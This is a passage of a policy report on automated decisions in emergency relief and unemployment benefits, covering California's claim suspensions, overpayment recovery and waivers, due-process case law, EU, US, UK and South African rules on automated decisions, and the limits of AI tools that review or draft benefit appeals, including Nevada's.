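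From January to September 2024, about 1.15 million people started the ID.me check for unemployment benefits, and about 147,000 did not pass it. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* reports that ID.me attributed 7,028 of those cases, about 5%, to fraud. That share does not apply to the suspended claims, because ID.me may have missed some fraud and fraud was much more common in 2020.

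The case for paying during a notice period depends partly on how many of the 500,000 people who did not confirm their claims were honest. As a rough calculation, suppose the 600,000 who did confirm were four-fifths of the honest claimants affected. Then 150,000 of those who did not confirm were also honest, and 68% of the suspended claims were valid instead of 55%. If the state recovers 4% of the fraud, paying during a notice period costs less than stopping at once if each dollar delayed to an honest claimant does more than 45 cents of harm. If everyone who did not confirm was a criminal, the harm would have to exceed 80 cents per dollar.

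The department put the average benefit at about $282 a week, and a federal supplement of $300 a week restarted at the end of December. At those rates, with four weeks' notice, the department would have paid at most $1.2 billion to the 500,000 unconfirmed accounts and about $1.4 billion, on time, to the 600,000 confirmed ones. Both figures are too high, because some accounts had no benefits left. A shorter notice period would have cost less, provided the department had the ID.me links ready on the first day.

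### Paying while an interview is pending

Until July 2021, if California's Employment Development Department (EDD) noticed an eligibility question on an unemployment claim it was already paying, it stopped the payments until staff had investigated, often by interview. The Center for Workers' Rights, an advocacy group, sued and reached a settlement that ended this practice. Its lawyer said he knew of no other state where a lawsuit had forced such a change (KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*).

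Under the new rule, claimants qualified for "conditional payments" if they had received at least one week of benefits, kept certifying that they were eligible, and waited at least two weeks for an answer. KQED's *Still Waiting for Unemployment?* describes Abdul Adam, a bus driver whose claim had been pending since March. He had moved in with two of his children and planned to use the money to repay loans.

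The expected-loss comparison favours this rule. The claimants had already passed the identity checks, so the remaining questions were usually about matters such as availability for work. Even if one in five proved ineligible and the state recovered only 10% of what it had paid them, paying would cause less expected loss than withholding payment if each dollar delayed did an eligible claimant more than about 23 cents of harm. The state also paid weekly or fortnightly, so it could stop as soon as staff found a problem.

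Paying people while they wait could also reduce the workload. In one week that July, staff answered about 248,000 of three million calls. Daniela Urban, the Center's director, expected people to call far less if they were receiving money.

Conditional payments had reached more than 455,000 claimants by the end of 2021, according to the California Employment Development Department's *2021 Year in Review*. They did not help people who had never received a first payment, and about 150,000 claimants were still waiting for an interview in December. The review does not include how many conditional payments went to ineligible people, the figure that would best test the rule.

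### The claims California paid first in 2020

California had already paid claims before checking eligibility, on a much larger scale. In March 2020 the state official who oversees the department told it to pay claims without checking whether people were able and available to work. The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department went further and stopped most eligibility reviews. By December it had put off 12.7 million eligibility questions affecting up to 2.4 million claimants. Staff needed about 30 minutes for each question, so answering even half of them would take more than three million hours, or the work of roughly 1,500 full-time staff for a year.

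For eight weeks that spring, the department also paid people without requiring the usual fortnightly certification that they were still eligible. Nearly 1.7 million claimants received more than $5.5 billion this way. In the summer it asked them to certify for those weeks, and about two-thirds had done so by late November. In ordinary years, the department demanded repayment of about 3% of benefits, and the auditor used that rate to predict demands of more than $160 million for these payments.

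The auditor gave a hypothetical example of a fitness teacher whom the department had told not to certify. She starts teaching part-time online and reports the income, but nobody at the department reads her message. Months later she owes money she may have spent. More than 400,000 online messages from real claimants about mistakes in claims went unanswered between March and October 2020. The department closed them in November without replying, reasoning that most of the senders had probably been paid by then. But some had written because they feared a penalty for being overpaid.

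The department hired the consulting firm Accenture to sort the postponed cases by the risk that the claimant was ineligible (California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation 8 Responses*). The department expected to finish the work by July 2022 but finished on 30 April 2023, more than three years after the first payments. It had asked the federal government for permission to waive many of the resulting debts at once, but withdrew the request after the reviews were done (California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation 11 Responses*).

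State law sets a two-year limit for demanding repayment when there was no fraud, so the state may have lost the right to collect on some of the oldest cases. The department's updates to the auditor do not include the number of people who had to repay. The auditor had recommended a law requiring the department to publish, every six months, how much it had demanded, waived and recovered.

### Asking for proof a year later

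A federal law of December 2020 led to other demands. In late 2021, after the self-employed programme had ended, the department began asking recipients to prove that they had been working or planning to work before the pandemic interrupted their work or plans. It first contacted nearly 900,000 of the programme's 2.9 million recipients (KQED's *EDD begins punitive approach*), and the number later reached about 1.4 million.

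Proof of eligibility was harder to find by then. CalMatters' *EDD wants its jobless money back. But some people can't pay* (2022) describes a musician who had lost her papers when her home burned in a wildfire and a tattoo artist who worked for cash. By October 2022, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had identified $8.9 billion in benefits paid to people who had not verified their eligibility. The department said the missing verification did not necessarily mean fraud.

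Claimants in California who are told to repay benefits can appeal both the finding that they were ineligible and the overpayment notice to the state appeals board (California Employment Development Department's *Claim Status*). They can also ask the department to waive the debt if they were not at fault and repayment would cause hardship. CalMatters reported a hardship limit of $1,351 a month for a single person. None of the people its reporters interviewed knew that waivers existed. Claimants who lose an appeal and get no waiver usually have 48 months to repay.

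### How much money came back

The table shows what states had reported by September 2022 for the three main federal pandemic programmes.

| Programme | Overpayments identified | Recovered | Waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for the self-employed | $15.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Extra weeks after ordinary benefits ran out | $2.9 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Weekly supplement | $18.7 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.0 billion |
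| Total | $36.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.8 billion |

These official recovery rates, which exclude waived debts, overstate the share of overpayments that states recovered because they count only the overpayments that staff had identified. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated the true total at $118.1 billion, and $2.5 billion is about 2% of that. A state can raise its rate by identifying fewer overpayments. California's 18% was double the national average, but AEI's *Pandemic unemployment fraud data continue to amaze* points out that the state had identified and recovered very little for a labour force of its size.

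Recovery can continue for years, so the final share will be higher than 2%. Maryland's labour secretary said the state had recovered over $500 million in 2025, although an audit found that it had missed the chance to recover $760 million (WTOP's *Maryland Labor Dept. missed chance to recover $760 million in overpaid unemployment*).

States recovered only $145 million of the $3.6 billion in payments they had classed as fraud, or 4%. Recovery is much easier when the recipient is known and still on benefits. In July 2020 a contractor in Pennsylvania paid about $305 million twice by mistake. The state deducted the extra money from people's later benefits and eventually waived the remaining $11 million, so it appears to have recovered most of the money. But these deductions take money from people who are still out of work, so states that use them need a hardship limit.

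### Waiving debts in bulk

By June 2023, 47 states had waived $10.9 billion, or 22%, of the overpayments they did not class as fraud, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025). California had reported no waivers under the federal programmes, though the auditors thought state reports were incomplete. Federal law allowed a waiver if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be "contrary to equity and good conscience". States could apply that test case by case or, in seven approved situations, waive many debts at once.

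Michigan and Massachusetts accounted for over half of the total. Massachusetts let people request a waiver online with a few clicks and no supporting documents. The auditors examined 125 of these waivers and rejected all of them because the state had no record of applying the legal test. This missing documentation does not establish that the claimants could have afforded to repay, although the original letters suggested that some were at fault.

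Michigan's errors were clearer. In a sample of 400 waivers, the auditors found 68 for people who had said they were available for work when the state had determined they were not. One had refused to rearrange classes to take a full-time job. The auditors also found five cases of confirmed fraud. They estimated that Michigan had improperly waived about $239 million, roughly 6% of the $4.2 billion it forgave.

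Checking each debt individually would have caught more of these mistakes, but it would have created another queue. Michigan alone waived 760,000 claims. California allowed 30 minutes for an eligibility question, and at that rate reviewing Michigan's claims would take 380,000 hours. A state could instead check a sample of small debts for fraud, then waive the small debts in bulk and keep reviewers for the larger ones.

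### Redress after payment

An agency that pays disputed claims first can still get eligibility wrong later, when it decides who must repay. Suppose it pays 100,000 disputed claims, 80,000 of them valid, and asks every recipient for proof of eligibility two years later. If 15% of the eligible recipients and all of the ineligible ones can't provide it, the agency sends 32,000 demands for repayment, 12,000 of them to people who were eligible.

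The 12,000 eligible people told to repay are still far fewer than the 80,000 who would have waited for their money if the agency had withheld it. But failing to appeal leaves them worse off than if they had been refused at the start. A refused claimant who does not appeal goes without the benefit, while a claimant who ignores a demand owes money they have already spent. If only one in five of the 12,000 appeals, 9,600 people will owe money that they were entitled to keep.

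An agency can prevent many of these errors by telling people when it pays them that the money is provisional, as California does with conditional payments, and by asking for evidence straight away. If it asked within a month, while claimants still had their payslips and could reach their former employers, and only 5% of the eligible people failed to prove their case, wrong demands would fall from 12,000 to 4,000.

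## What the law requires when relief is urgent

California gave claimants no warning before it suspended 1.1 million unemployment claims, and South Africa barred people from adding evidence when they appealed. Both governments could cite an emergency, but whether that legally excuses them depends on the country, whether the claimant was already receiving money, and in some places whether the software counts as AI.

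### A hearing before the money stops

In the 1960s New York City could end a person's welfare payments on seven days' notice. Recipients could object in writing, but they could not argue their case in person before an independent official until the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to three, that this violated due process, because an eligible person would have nothing to live on while proving their eligibility.

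Officials therefore have to hold the hearing before they stop payments. They must give detailed reasons, let the recipient speak, present evidence and question witnesses against them, and have someone impartial decide based on what came out at the hearing. Recipients may bring a lawyer, though the state need not pay for one. The Court set no deadline for the decision, but the state keeps paying until it decides, so any delay costs the state money.

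*Goldberg* protects people who already receive benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether people whose first application is refused have the same protection. Many lower courts think they do, including the appeals court that ruled in August 2026 for two people refused food aid in Missouri. An applicant has a claim the Constitution protects if the statute requires the agency to pay everyone who qualifies, and a much weaker claim if the statute only allows the agency to pay them.

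After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, courts considered how due process applies to disaster relief. In *ACORN v. FEMA* (2006), a federal judge found the agency's letters to evacuees too unclear to satisfy due process and ordered better explanations. In *Ridgely v. FEMA* (2008), an appeals court held that FEMA's regulations did not by themselves entitle evacuees to continued rent payments. FEMA applicants have a stronger legal basis in the Stafford Act, the federal disaster relief law, which gives them a right to appeal and requires FEMA to answer within 90 days.

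### Weighing the cost of more procedure

Six years after *Goldberg*, the Court declined to extend it to disability benefits. George Eldridge had lost his after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court held that he could have his hearing afterwards, and it told judges to weigh three things:

- the claimant's interest in the benefit, including the harm a mistake would do;
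- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take.

Eldridge lost even though claimants in his position waited more than a year for a final decision. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court assumed many claimants had other resources or could turn to welfare. It also thought doctors' reports were easier to judge on paper than a person's truthfulness.

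The Court also faced a high overturn rate, with hearings reversing 58.6% of the decisions that claimants took that far. The justices gave this limited weight because claimants could add new evidence at every stage. California's unemployment department makes the same argument today. The justices preferred the reversal rate among all refusals, which was 12.2%. Using that figure means assuming that everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused, and FEMA's outreach in Puerto Rico shows how unsafe that assumption can be.

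The test leads to different results for different kinds of one-off relief payments. Money for food after a flood resembles the welfare in *Goldberg*, because the claimant's family may have nothing else and may have to sell its tools before back pay arrives. A repair grant to a homeowner with savings is closer to Eldridge's case. The risk of error depends on the reason for refusal. If a lease is missing, a short message asking for it is enough, but if a bank deposit was misread, the claimant needs to be able to explain it to a person.

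The table estimates the cost of three safeguards in the earlier example of a million claims, with its 440,000 refusals and 100 reviewers.

| Safeguard | Staff time | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hour hearing for everyone before refusal | 220,000 hours | 367 |
| Half-hour hearing after refusal, for those who ask | 44,000 hours | 73 |
| Text message before refusal, and five minutes to read each reply | 7,300 hours | 12 |

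A court using the *Mathews* test would probably not order the 440,000 hearings. It would have more trouble excusing an agency that sent no warning and read no replies, because warning people and reading their replies costs little and would catch many of the errors that a document can prove. People who still disagreed would need a hearing later, and the more urgent their need, the sooner the agency would have to hold it.

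Emergencies allow officials to act before a hearing. The usual precedent is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), in which the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it believed was rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards. The danger there came from delaying the seizure, whereas in a relief programme it usually comes from delaying payment. An emergency therefore justifies quick decisions but does little to justify ignoring a claimant's reply to a refusal. Suspected fraud justifies a short hold on a claim more easily than it justifies leaving the claimant without a way to respond.

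### Decisions by software alone in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing relief easily meets that test. The rule covers any automated use of personal data, so it applies to a simple comparison of identity numbers as well as to a predictive score.

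There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A relief programme will normally depend on the third, where the legislature chooses the safeguards. The regulation's preamble mentions human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision, but a hurried emergency law may define these safeguards badly.

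An agency cannot easily avoid Article 22 by having a contractor calculate the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the body that receives it relies on it heavily. Article 22 would probably still apply if a clerk confirmed the refusal of every applicant who scored below a cut-off.

A pandemic does not suspend these rights, but Article 23 lets member states restrict them by law for purposes that include public health, social security and the budget. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. A government could therefore justify delaying human review more easily than removing it. An agency normally has one month to tell a person what it has done about a request, or three if requests are complex or numerous. It might claim to have met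 this deadline by replying that a review was under way.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Under point 5(a) of Annex III, these include systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance or that grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. According to Recital 58, applicants typically depend on these benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities.

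In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, examples of systems in the category include one that checks an application against outside databases and decides eligibility, one that flags possible fraud for a human to investigate, and one that ranks applicants for income support when money or staff are short. The Commission treats a delay in access as a serious effect, so the last example matters for queues like Nowak's, in which the software never rejects anyone. The category excludes software that only chooses which official should handle a case and, in effect, tools that translate an application for an official who decides.

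A gap in the Act matters more for relief than any of these examples. Its definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The fraud scores that California bought and Togo's estimates from phone records would count as AI. South Africa's check against an unemployment register and Missouri's automatic refusal after 30 days probably would not, although they turned away far more people. A European claimant refused by a system like these two would have to rely on the GDPR.

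The Act's rule on human oversight, which the European Commission sets out in *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it out of habit, and disregard or reverse its output. They do not have to review every refusal. The requirement that two people confirm a result applies only to biometric identification. An agency could therefore meet Article 14 with a small team that has the authority to overrule the software but almost no time to do so.

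Article 86 lets anyone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). It sets no time limit and gives no right to a new decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to mount an effective challenge. Otherwise, an agency could describe its scoring system accurately and still leave the person it refused with no grounds to dispute the decision.

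#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Explanation (Article 86) and emergency derogation (Article 46) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk classification and human oversight, for new benefit systems | 2 December 2027 |
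| The same duties, for public authorities' existing systems that have had no significant redesign | 2 August 2030 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 exists now, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Because of the postponement, the provision that makes relief systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so a person refused relief after a flood this winter could not count on that right. A government that was using the same software before December 2027 could keep using it until August 2030 without meeting the oversight rules, if it did not change the design significantly.

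Two provisions in the amendments could also help outsiders find common errors. Under strict conditions, agencies may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to check a system for bias, though they are not required to. Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the national regulator. A family refused relief could not get these documents on its own, but an equality body could use them to show that a score was unfair to a whole region.

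#### The emergency derogation

Article 46 allows only a limited exception to the Act's rules in a disaster. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, a national regulator can let a system start before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the regulator must still conclude that the system meets the requirements, including human oversight.

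Civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission if there is an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and request it during or after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the system's results. This is harder for relief decisions than for a flood map, because people will have spent the money by then. The article does not settle whether the payments remain valid or whether the agency must reopen the claims it refused.

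The derogation saves little time for a benefit system, because the provider carries out the assessment itself. It does not affect Article 86 or the GDPR, so a government that wanted to limit a claimant's right to challenge a refusal would need other legislation.

### Current policy for US federal agencies

In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent all US federal agencies a memorandum replacing the previous administration's rules on AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as access to critical government services. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the staff who operate them. They must also give people affected a timely human review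 and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Agencies can use an existing appeals process and should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the claimant.

Federal agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. They reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to figures cited by Caputo.

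Two exceptions could weaken the policy in an emergency. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including human review, if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A disaster agency with half a million pending claims could make that argument. But the officer must decide personally, justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are also exempt, if the officer certifies them. Most relief programmes are short, but a national one is unlikely to qualify as limited in scale.

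A waiver under the memorandum would not cancel the statutory right to appeal FEMA's decisions, because the memorandum cannot override an act of Congress. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so claimants cannot enforce it. It does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food aid. Like the AI Act, it excludes software that follows only rules written by people.

### The United Kingdom and South Africa

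The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These rules don't apply if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The Act also requires organisations to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days, but not to correct a wrong refusal by then.

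After the change, a relief agency can automate refusals without meeting one of the three European exceptions, so the claimant's main protection becomes the quality of the agency's review after the decision.

In South Africa, section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that is intended to build a profile of a person, such as their creditworthiness, health, location or conduct. It is debatable whether a match against one payroll register is a profile, but a test that reads a month of bank deposits more plausibly is. Section 71 makes an exception for decisions governed by a law that specifies appropriate measures to protect people. A law governed the emergency grant, but the bar on new evidence, which Twala removed in 2025, would have been hard to defend as an appropriate measure.

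South Africans can also use a general administrative law, the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which normally requires officials to give people notice and a chance to make representations before a decision that harms them. Officials may depart from this if it is reasonable and justifiable, and urgency is one factor. A refused person has 90 days to ask for written reasons, and officials have 90 days to provide them. For a grant that SASSA decides monthly, it could make three more decisions before the reasons arrive.

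### An international standard, and the position of aid agencies

The standard that best describes a good appeal is Recommendation 202, adopted in 2012 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work and social protection. It asks governments to establish in law complaint and appeal procedures that are impartial, transparent, effective, simple, rapid, accessible and inexpensive, with no charge to the applicant. It covers basic social security generally and makes no exception for emergencies. It is not binding, but campaigners and courts can judge procedures against it.

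Aid agencies outside government fall under only some of these rules. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* apply to the state, so they do not require an American charity to give a hearing to a family it refuses. The AI Act's entry on benefits covers public authorities and those acting for them, and Nowak concludes that it covers a charity scoring its own caseload only if the charity acts on a public authority's behalf. The GDPR covers more aid agencies because it applies to organisations established in the EU wherever they process data. A French charity that chose recipients in Togo from their phone records would have to comply with it. UN agencies have legal immunities that generally prevent recipients from enforcing national law against them.

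Many agencies have voluntarily adopted the Core Humanitarian Standard, which commits them to dealing with complaints, but a family refused relief cannot enforce that commitment in court. A donor government could partly fix this by requiring agencies to offer free appeals as a condition of its grants.

| Rule | Notice and reasons | Human review | Deadline | Remedy | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
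| *Goldberg* | Both, before payments stop | Hearing before the cut-off | None, but payments continue | Benefit continues if the claimant wins | US public bodies |
| *Mathews* | Depends on the weighing | Hearing, possibly after the cut-off | None fixed | Back pay | US public bodies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Information about the logic used | Yes, or safeguards set by national law | One to three months to report on a request | Contest the decision; regulator; court | Public and private bodies, including charities |
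| EU AI Act | Explanation on request | Staff able to overrule the system | None | No new decision under Article 86 | Public authorities and those acting for them |
| US memorandum | Through the agency's own process | "When appropriate" | "Timely" | Appeal, with no right to sue under the memorandum | Federal agencies |
| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | On request | 30 days to acknowledge a complaint | Contest the decision; regulator; court | Public and private bodies, including charities |
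| South Africa, section 71 | Depends on the authorising law | Not specified | None | Regulator; court | Public and private bodies, including charities |
| ILO Recommendation 202 | Procedures set out in law | Impartial appeal | "Rapid" | Free appeal | Governments, voluntarily |

### What no rule sets

None of the rules in the table sets a maximum wait for a decision on a relief appeal. Where another law does, the agency may face no consequence for missing the deadline. For example, FEMA has 90 days to decide an appeal, but an appeal still undecided on day 91 does not succeed automatically. Judge Harpool tried to set numerical limits on Missouri's phone waits, but the appeals court cancelled his order.

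None of them requires a minimum number of reviewers either, although a deadline implies one. To decide the 88,000 appeals in the million-claim example within 30 working days, at 20 minutes each, an agency needs about 163 reviewers. If a legislature put the 30-day limit in an emergency law without paying for the 63 additional reviewers, the agency would miss the deadline.

The rules also do not address the problems that affected most claimants in the earlier cases. They do not limit the share of eligible people an agency may refuse. Nor do they require it to pay a first-time applicant during an appeal, or to reopen other refusals after one appeal exposes a faulty record.

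An emergency law could deal with the missing deadline by borrowing from *Goldberg*. If an appeal passed its deadline and a sample had shown that most appeals in its group were sound, the agency would pay the claimant provisionally until it decided. Delay would then cost the agency money, giving it a reason to hire reviewers before the backlog formed.

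## Can software review refusals made by software?

The agency in the million-claim example has too few reviewers to decide its appeals within 30 working days. Some agencies hope to close such gaps with generative AI, which can read documents and write text. Nevada has bought a system to draft decisions on unemployment appeals, and Australia's workplace tribunal is building tools for its staff. Caputo expects this kind of software to let agencies work through masses of claims. Whether the software helps a wrongly refused person depends on which part of the review it does and what evidence it is given.

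### Four jobs in a review

An agency can use software to sort appeals so that reviewers first open the cases most likely to be mistakes. Sorting does not reduce the total work, but it changes how long each person waits. If the sorter put 80% of the 12,000 eligible appellants in the first quarter of the queue, 9,600 of them would have an answer within about 12 working days, compared with 3,000 if the order were random. The other 2,400 would wait about 31 days on average instead of 24. But a sorter trained on South Africa's appeal results, where the tribunal reportedly refuses 99%, would learn to rate almost every appeal as weak.

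Software can also gather missing evidence before a reviewer opens the file. If a refusal depends on an old payroll entry, the software can text the claimant to ask for a dismissal letter. With the file complete, a reviewer might decide the case in five minutes instead of 20. But if an agency let software close a case after an unanswered text, it would create a new cause of wrongful refusal, as California did when it disqualified people for not answering requests for information.

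Software that drafts a decision for a person to sign saves that person reading and writing time. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, are approved to use Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions. Copilot produces outlines and summaries but cannot analyse evidence. A draft does harm when it omits the document that should decide the case and the person signing it does not notice.

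Software that decides appeals alone would save all 29,300 hours of review in the example and could answer within minutes. But a claimant could not explain a bank deposit to a person, and one fault in the software would affect every similar case. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has ruled out letting software decide alone. Its chief operating officer promises in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that AI will support investigators and that people will make the decisions.

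### How a second check repeats the first

A software reviewer can be accurate in general and still miss the mistakes that matter, because it may share them with the software that made the refusal. An invented case shows how:

1. A payroll file dated 31 March lists a woman as employed at a bakery, which dismisses her on 3 April.
2. In May, the agency's software matches her identity number with the file and refuses her claim.
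3. She appeals, and the agency passes the case to a second program, a newer and more capable model from another company.
4. The second program reads the claim, the rule and the payroll entry. The rule excludes employed people and the file lists her as employed, so the program upholds the refusal.
5. The agency records that two separate systems agreed.

The second program's decision followed from the information it had. A better model would have reached the same decision, though its letter might have been more convincing. A newer payroll file, the dismissal letter or a call to the bakery could have changed the result.

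The next table applies this to the 12,000 eligible people who appeal in the million-claim example. The software refused half of them because of the outdated payroll file.

| Second check | Share of eligible people it wrongly refuses | Eligible appellants refused again |
|---|---|---|
| Uses separate evidence | 10% | 1,200 |
| Uses separate evidence but is less accurate | 20% | 2,400 |
| Different model, same payroll file | 10% | about 6,300 |
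| Same software, same records | 10% | 12,000 |

In the third row, the second check repeats all 6,000 refusals caused by the payroll file and wrongly refuses about 5% of the other eligible people, roughly 300 more. A mediocre reviewer with separate evidence therefore leaves far fewer people wrongly refused than a better one that uses the same file. An agency that bought a second model without buying or collecting new data would be paying mainly to repeat the first model's decisions.

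Reviewing software can also repeat an error if it follows the same rule as the software that made the refusal. In *Barry v. Lyon*, which Daw and colleagues discuss, a reviewing program that followed the same agency manual would have enforced the unlawful condition too. One way to catch such an error would be to give the reviewing program the statute as well as the manual.

### A simulation of AI flags in food aid

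A reviewer with the same file can still catch some errors, such as a wage that an official mistyped from a payslip. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates how much this might be worth to the American states that run SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. A state just above the limit would owe 5% of its total benefits, which can amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

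States can reduce errors by having an experienced official check cases before any money goes out. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of choosing what to check:

- a statistical risk score, which ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error but does not show where the error is;
- AI flags, each pointing to a particular discrepancy in the file;
- both together, with reviewers checking the flagged cases first in order of risk and then searching the unflagged ones.

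The data came from federal quality control, in which auditors re-examine a random sample of cases and record each error and its cause. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on the 2022 and 2023 records and tested all three methods on 2024. The simulation created flags by taking the errors the auditors had found, leaving some out at random and adding false ones, so no AI read any case file.

The assumptions are that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, that 80% of its flags are correct, and that a reviewer who checks a correct flag fixes the error 80% of the time. The first and third together mean that reviewers correct 64% of detectable errors. Checking a flag takes five minutes. A reviewer without a flag spends ten minutes on each part of a case, such as earnings or housing costs, and has a 50% chance of fixing whatever is wrong there.

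These assumptions explain most of the difference in checking time. Since 64% of flag checks end in a correction, each correction takes about eight minutes of checking. If a reviewer without flags found errors in one in five of the parts she opened, each correction would take 100 minutes.

| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27 (including the District of Columbia) |
|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 25 |
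| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

In the 25 places where both the risk score and the combined method reached the target, the risk score typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone worked quickly in California but ran out of visible errors in Massachusetts, leaving it above the limit. The risk score costs 2.8 times as much as the combined method if ordinary reviewers do better than assumed and fix 80% of the errors in the parts they check, and 4.2 times as much if each flag takes ten minutes to check. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried.

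The figures don't measure how well a real language model would find errors, since the 80% rates are assumptions. They also leave out the cost of building the system and the time officials spend correcting a case after the review. For wrongful refusals, the larger limitation is that the data include only households already receiving food aid, not people whom a state refused. Chohlas-Wood warns that the extra review could delay approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents, and recommends that trials measure both.

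Chohlas-Wood also assumes that AI cannot flag unreported income or a wrong record from a federal computer match. The second limit is the payroll problem again. Flags of this kind would probably have missed most of the wrongful refusals in South Africa's and Brazil's database checks unless the claimant had sent a document that contradicted the record.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada is trying a drafting tool in actual benefit appeals. Its Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation still had more than 10,000 undecided appeals in the summer of 2024, 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic. The state began working with Google in September 2023 and approved a contract in August 2024. The project costs $2.6 million in total.

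Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how Nevada uses software in these appeals. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, holds a hearing by video. Software transcribes the hearing, compares it with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision, which the referee verifies. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the system uses an existing model and writes its answer from passages it retrieves from a database of unemployment law and past appeals.

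This design avoids part of the shared-error problem, because the claimant has already given evidence to a person at the hearing. The software can use her explanation of why a payroll entry is wrong if it gives her testimony enough weight. The hearing still takes as long as before, which limits the savings.

Nevada wanted to start using AI for unemployment appeals in 2024, but accuracy problems delayed it. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department expected to launch the tool within weeks. In tests on old appeals, the software had cited the wrong law and overlooked some of the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems, but teaching the system to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought." A later opinion column in the same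 outlet describes the tool as already in use.

Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, claims that the department cut the time to a decision by up to 75% and consistently beat federal timeliness standards. Those claims are hard to reconcile with a tool that had not launched by March 2026, though some may come from tests. The entry gives no figures for accuracy, the share of drafts that referees changed or the share of claimants who won, so it offers little evidence about whether claimants are better off.

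The time saved is uncertain as well. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the software can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the software, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. Long cases might be much quicker with the software, but simple ones could take longer than before.

Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the software's decision correct. Software could meet that target and still reject many valid appeals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claimants should win. If the software correctly rejects 690 of the 700 invalid appeals but grants only 210 of the 300 valid ones, it is right 90% of the time but turns away 30% of the eligible people. A relief agency that buys such a tool should set separate targets for valid and invalid appeals.

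AI can be used in appeals without the claimant's consent, which is one of state senator Dina Neal's objections. Mistakes may also be hard to correct later, because a Nevada court cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own, as Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) explains. If a referee signs a faulty draft, a judge may treat it as the considered view of the official who heard the claimant.

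### Whether people correct the draft

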